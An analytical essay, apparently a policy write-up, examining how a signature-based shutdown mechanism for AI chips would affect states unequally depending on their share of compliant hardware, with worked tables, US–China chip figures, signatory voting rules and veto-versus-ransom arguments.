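The effect depends on what access comes with the chips. If buyers could read the whole chip's layout and destroy samples they chose themselves, they would have much better evidence than Chinese regulators had about the H20, and the strict rule would make that evidence easier to interpret. If the manufacturer published only the weekly check and kept the rest secret, suspicion would be harder to settle than it is now, because buyers would know the chip had a stopping circuit but could not find out what else was connected to it.

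## When a shutdown of all compliant chips falls mainly on one side

A shutdown can hurt one country far more than another because it stops only compliant chips, which countries may own in very different proportions. This can happen even if inspectors find no hidden switch, the firmware works as declared, and the signatories publish every message.

Suppose state A has 100 units of AI computing power, 95 of them compliant, and state B has 40 units, 20 of them compliant. The signatories withhold the weekly message:

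| | Before the stop | Compliant | After the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| State B | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 115 | 25 |

A had 2.5 times as much computing power as B and now has a quarter as much, even though the shutdown treated every compliant chip the same. The total falls by 82%, which is also below Buterin's target of 90 to 99%.

If a and b are the two states' totals, and c_A and c_B are their coverage, the ratio after a stop is

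(a/b) × (1 − c_A)/(1 − c_B)

A shutdown leaves the ratio of two states' computing power unchanged only if their coverage is equal. Small differences in coverage matter most when coverage is high. A state with 95% coverage keeps 5% of its computing power, five times the share that a state with 99% coverage keeps.

Raising B's coverage to 95% or lowering A's to 50% would restore A's lead. With B at 95%, a stop would leave A with 5 units and B with 2, cutting the total by 95%. With A at 50%, it would leave them with 50 and 20, cutting the total by only half. A can lower its own coverage without anyone's agreement. Unequal coverage therefore gives the more dependent state a reason to keep chips out of the scheme, which makes a stop less effective for everybody.

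### Where the gaps in coverage come from

Chips made before the scheme begins have no lock. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of computing power keeps growing at that rate, every new chip is compliant, and nobody retires old chips, then the old chips' share of the total after t years is 2.5⁻ᵗ. Compliant chips would provide 90% of computing power after about two and a half years and 99% after about five.

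Under these assumptions, a stop returns each state to the stock it had when the scheme began. If the stop came after two years, a state whose computing power had grown 2.5-fold a year would lose 84% of it, while one whose computing power had grown 1.5-fold a year would lose 56%. The faster builder loses any lead it has gained since the scheme began but keeps any lead it had before.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of the older chips, based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections and, where possible, a recall to add the missing hardware. They expect the census to find most of these chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own the great majority. But they concede that nobody could conclusively prove that a government had no secret data centre, and that governments might press companies to falsify their records. *Toward a Global Regime*, which proposes chips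 with a finite budget of computation, also treats tracking and regulation as essential to a pause button, along with the locks.

New chips made outside the scheme are a more lasting problem than older chips, which become less important over time. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country able to make its own chips could start producing them without the lock. No technical mechanism would prevent this, so the other parties would have to notice and respond. Aarne and Petrie mention that the supply chain could be deliberately spread out so that no state or bloc can make AI chips alone, and note that no state today has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

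Buterin expects governments to want a military exemption, and even a small one can matter a great deal. If A's five remaining units all belong to its army, a stop shuts down the chips used by A's companies, hospitals and universities and leaves the army as the country's only large user of AI. If militaries are also the most likely cause of a catastrophe, as Buterin believes, the most dangerous work might continue. Rivals would find it hard to check whether it had, because governments do not like to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a site could stay cut off from all networks and release only a short, verifiable statement that it was complying with the rules.

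The line between industrial and consumer hardware also creates gaps. Aarne and Petrie write that Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data centre chips, and may be better value. They still think governments could probably exempt gaming chips, because too few exist for a large secret project, a single buyer collecting them would attract attention, and training a very powerful model across many home computers will probably never be practical. They also suggest a small tax on features such as fast network connections, to discourage manufacturers from making consumer chips that work well in large groups.

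Any technical threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design chips just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 for the Chinese market. But thresholds can work, and Aarne and Petrie cite the American export rules as an example. After the government revised the rules in October 2023, buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling, which suggests that the new definition covered the relevant chips.

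Other governments cannot see the remaining gap. If engineers in A secretly defeat the lock on 45 of A's 95 compliant chips, A's official coverage stays at 95% but its real coverage falls to 50%. Other governments would find out only when the chips kept running during a pause, and perhaps not even then if A hid them.

### Who has the chips in 2026

A scheme that covered all American-designed chips would cover nearly all new AI computing power. According to the data site Voronoi, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. American companies designed about 97% of this total and Huawei about 3%. The Chinese share is probably a little higher, because the figures leave out Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors.

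Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's best chips need high-bandwidth memory, and if the company could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with very generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

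An agreement on coverage would have to count computing power rather than chips. Huawei's 1.5 million chips number about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. Similarly, Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips but as much as two thirds of installed capacity.

The scheme would also have to include every large American chip designer. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of them are chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If only Nvidia's chips had locks, a shutdown would leave Google with nearly 80% of its computing power and companies that rely on Nvidia with almost none. Google's advantage would also be growing, since shipments of its chips doubled within three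 months to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

AI computing power is split about as unevenly by country as by designer. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's ownership data show that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%.

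Smuggling probably explains much of the difference, since the ownership data exclude it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Official trade data also give some indication of its size. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

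The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating its figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds, because the data are incomplete and China's infrastructure is opaque. Governments negotiating over a global signature would have the same difficulty, since they would have to agree on each country's coverage without knowing how many chips it had.

### A stop between the United States and China

Suppose that a few years from now the United States still has 72% of AI computing power, China has 10% and everyone else has 18%. The scheme covers all new American-designed chips but no Chinese-designed ones. Coverage is 98% outside China and 50% inside it.

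| | Before the stop | After the stop |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 1.4 |
| China | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 18 | 0.4 |
| World | 100 | 6.8 |

World computing power falls by 93%, which is within Buterin's target. But the United States, which had seven times as much as China, ends up with less than a third as much. China's coverage has little effect on the global total, because China has only a tenth of the world's computing power. Even if China had no compliant chips, the worldwide cut would be 88%. A scheme could therefore come close to its global target and still be unacceptable to the United States.

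The 50% coverage figure is an assumption, but the trend is towards chips outside the scheme. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) says Huawei expected its AI processor revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others.

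China's remaining five units would still be useful. Companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 5% of that stock would be a million. The American laboratory xAI was then among the leading developers with about two thirds as much. The comparison somewhat overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because the unit reflects their performance on paper and Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's. Still, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 used only compliant chips and Horinger used none, Horinger would have more working capacity during a pause.

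New production would widen the gap. In a normal year, a company that produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia falls further behind. During a pause, Nvidia's new compliant chips would be useless, while Huawei could keep delivering working chips. A pause of one to two years would be long enough for this to matter, unless the agreement also stopped Chinese factories or required them to add the lock.

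Export controls conflict with the aim of a shutdown that affects both sides. By keeping American chips out of China, the controls make China rely on chips without a lock, so a global shutdown would affect it less. Selling China compliant chips would let a shutdown reach a larger share of its computing power, but would also increase the total. Smuggling a compliant chip into China likewise undermines the export controls but makes the chip's new owner depend on the weekly message.

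Coverage could also be lopsided in the other direction. If the law required locks only on exported chips, as Huizenga's amendment does with security mechanisms, a shutdown could cut the world's computing power by at most 28%, because the American 72% would be unaffected. Other countries would see this as an American off-switch for foreign chips, even if the signature were neutral.

### When it pays to withhold the signature

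A signatory that wants to hurt a rival has to stop its own compliant chips too. Let w be the value to the signatory of one unit lost by the rival, compared with one unit of its own. If w is 1, the signatory would willingly give up a unit to destroy one of the rival's. Withholding pays if

w × rival's loss > own loss

In the first example, a shutdown would take 95 units from A and 20 from B. A would gain from it only if w is above 4.75, but B would gain with a w of just over 0.21, so B could benefit without being especially hostile.

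B's incentive depends on its own coverage:

| Compliant share of B's 40 units | B's own loss | A's loss | Withholding pays for B if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38 | 95 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 20 | 95 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 2 | 95 | 0.02 |

As B's coverage falls, B loses less computing power in a stop and the deterrent disappears. Equal coverage does not completely remove B's incentive, because the smaller state always has fewer units to lose. But with 95% coverage on both sides, A would still have 2.5 times as much computing power as B after the stop, so B would gain time to catch up but not an immediate lead.

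The formula leaves out the possibility that third countries whose chips had stopped would impose sanctions on B, or that A would retaliate in ways unrelated to AI. It also leaves out that a unit of computing power is worth more to a country whose banks and hospitals depend on it than to one that uses AI mainly for research.

Buterin wants the signatories to be major international bodies. Such a body may own no AI chips, so its loss in the formula could be zero. Only its mandate, its reputation and the governments that fund it would deter it from refusing to sign. If those governments had very different coverage, the ones that stood to lose little could press the body to refuse, and its decision would still look impartial to the public.

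### The signatory that has already freed itself

Aarne and Petrie describe the extreme version of this problem, in which an approver bypasses the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for the rest. Their example uses firmware updates that expire, but the tactic would work just as well with a weekly message. The approver's official coverage might be 95% while its real coverage was close to zero, so a refusal would do it almost no harm. The other states would have accepted it as a signatory because they believed it depended on the signature as much as they did.

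The danger depends on how the lock fails. If engineers have to open and alter every chip by hand, the approver can free its chips only gradually, and others may notice. A flaw in software or firmware could free a very large number of chips at once. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a sudden disadvantage could stop major states from joining an agreement that chips enforce automatically.

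They also offer a simple model of when a state would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. Losing an AI race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Winning the race is worth W, p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement does not pay if

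W × (1 − p) × q < 1

With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, the agreement holds as long as q is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie chose 10% partly because of a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That estimate allowed for international cooperation, so they assume the risk would be higher without it.

A signatory with a secret bypass might reasonably expect q to be far above 74%, since it could stop its rival's chips on the day it started the race. At q = 90%, the left side of the formula is about 1.2, so breaking the agreement is worth more to the signatory than keeping it. That would change only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 26%. The result also depends heavily on W. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, with p still at 10%, the agreement holds only when q is below 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge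 that treating defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe is unrealistic and can make agreements look more stable than they are.

For this reason they tend to favour agreements in which chips only report what they are doing. If one side cheats under such an agreement, the other can immediately drop its own restraint, which keeps q closer to 50%. Under a global signature, a state cannot respond this way if the signing rule requires the cheater's signature for its chips to run.

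### All three, any two or any one

As with the log operators, if chips need signatures from k of n signatories, any n − k + 1 of them can stop every chip by refusing. Three signatories allow three possible rules, which the table compares using two invented figures. Each signatory has a 2% chance per year of refusing without good reason, whether through malice, an accident or a lost key, and an 80% chance of agreeing to stop in a real emergency. The signatories decide independently, and refusals in the same year overlap.

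| Signatures the chips require | Who can stop every chip | Chance of an unjustified stop in a year | Chance that a justified stop happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one signatory | 5.9% | 99% |
| Any two | Any two together | 0.12% | 90% |
| Any one | Only all three together | 0.0008% | 51% |

Buterin's rule (first row) makes a justified pause almost certain but lets any signatory impose an unjustified one. If one signature is enough to keep the chips running, unjustified stops almost never happen, but a single signatory that disagrees can prevent a pause. In practice, allies would often withhold their signatures together, so the low figures in the third column are too optimistic.

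Requiring only two of the three signatures prevents a lone signatory that has freed its own chips from stopping everyone else's, because the other two can keep signing. It does not help if the cheater has an ally, because two signatories with low coverage could together stop, or threaten to stop, the chips that a third depends on.

Aarne and Petrie consider giving some states more votes than others, and think even large multinational companies might have enough influence to negotiate a vote. If authorizing the chips took seven of ten votes, a state with four could stop all of them by itself. Major states would probably insist on enough votes to protect themselves from hostile firmware rules. But in a vote on the weekly message, those same votes would also let each of them impose a shutdown, which leads back to a rule under which any major state can stop everyone's chips.

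None of these rules changes what each side loses. In the first example, a stop leaves A with 5 units and B with 20 whether one, two or all three signatories cause it. The rules also can't be used to single out A's compliant chips, because a message works either for everyone or for no one, depending on whether it has enough signatures.

If any one signature were enough to run the chips, a state could use device-specific licences to exempt only its own chips from a pause. Publishing a global signature would also restart its rival's compliant chips, so the state would gain no lead by breaking the pause unless it could keep the signature secret.

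### Ransom or bargaining power

A signatory that can stop every chip can gain from this power just by threatening to use it. In the first example, B could threaten to withhold its signature unless A shares its best AI models. A shutdown would lose A 95 units and B only 20, so A might accept almost any demand that would hurt it less than the shutdown. Aarne and Petrie warn that approvers could extract excessive concessions from one another in this way. Letting some approvers extend the current firmware without the rest is meant to prevent this.

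Aarne and Petrie also present the opposite view. Developing very powerful AI could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so perhaps it should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. A group of approvers could threaten to refuse approval unless the benefits are distributed more fairly or safety measures are made stricter. Aarne and Petrie compare a mutual veto to the deterrence proposed by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states discourage one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. A veto could have a similar effect with less risk of physical attacks.

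Weaker states would have good reason to want such a veto early. Aarne and Petrie argue that a state falling behind in AI has more leverage while its army and economy still matter than it will once the leader has a large technological advantage. The leader has little reason to grant a veto unless it fears a catastrophe or receives something in return. In their model, the weaker state could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader.

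Both views describe the same power, and other states cannot tell from a missing signature whether B is refusing for safety or as blackmail. B's coverage gives them some evidence. If B depends heavily on compliant chips and still refuses to sign, it is accepting a large loss, so its fear of the technology is probably genuine. If a shutdown would barely affect B's computing power, its stated reasons deserve more suspicion. The case for a veto is therefore much stronger when the states that hold it have high and verifiable coverage.

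Aarne and Petrie suggest making a veto less destructive by applying it only to chips used for AI research and development. Other chips would keep running existing AI systems, for example in hospitals. This would reduce the harm to ordinary users, but chips would no longer all follow the same rule, since the effect of a missing message would depend on the type of chip. The veto would also fall mainly on the few countries that develop the most advanced models, so a state with no leading AI company could threaten a stop with almost no harm to itself.

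### Countries with no signature to withhold

Most countries would not control any of the three signatures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power, China about 15%, and all other countries outside the United States about 11%. Countries that import all their AI chips from American companies would have coverage close to 100% once they had replaced their older hardware. A third state, C, with ten units, all compliant, would have none left after a stop that did not require its agreement.

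Such a country would still gain something from a global signature. A larger neighbour could not stop C's chips without stopping all other compliant chips, including those of the major powers, which would be a lot of disruption to accept in order to win a dispute with C. But C's protection depends on how much of the signature holders' own computing power a shutdown would stop. If those states keep large stocks of exempt chips, a shutdown does them little harm, and C can lose the use of all its chips over a dispute between other countries.

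Aarne and Petrie propose a shared seat for smaller states, which would give C a voice. They see it as a way to persuade such states to join and cooperate, since those states would otherwise have little reason to. But if chips required every signature, the group sharing the seat could stop the whole world's chips by refusing to sign. Larger states might agree to the seat only if a refusal required a large majority of the group's members.

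C could also stay out, as Buterin's target allows. But companies from A and B could build data centres in C with older or unlocked chips and use them over the internet during a pause. The computing power still running would count as C's in the statistics, but most of the benefit would go to whichever larger state had rented it.
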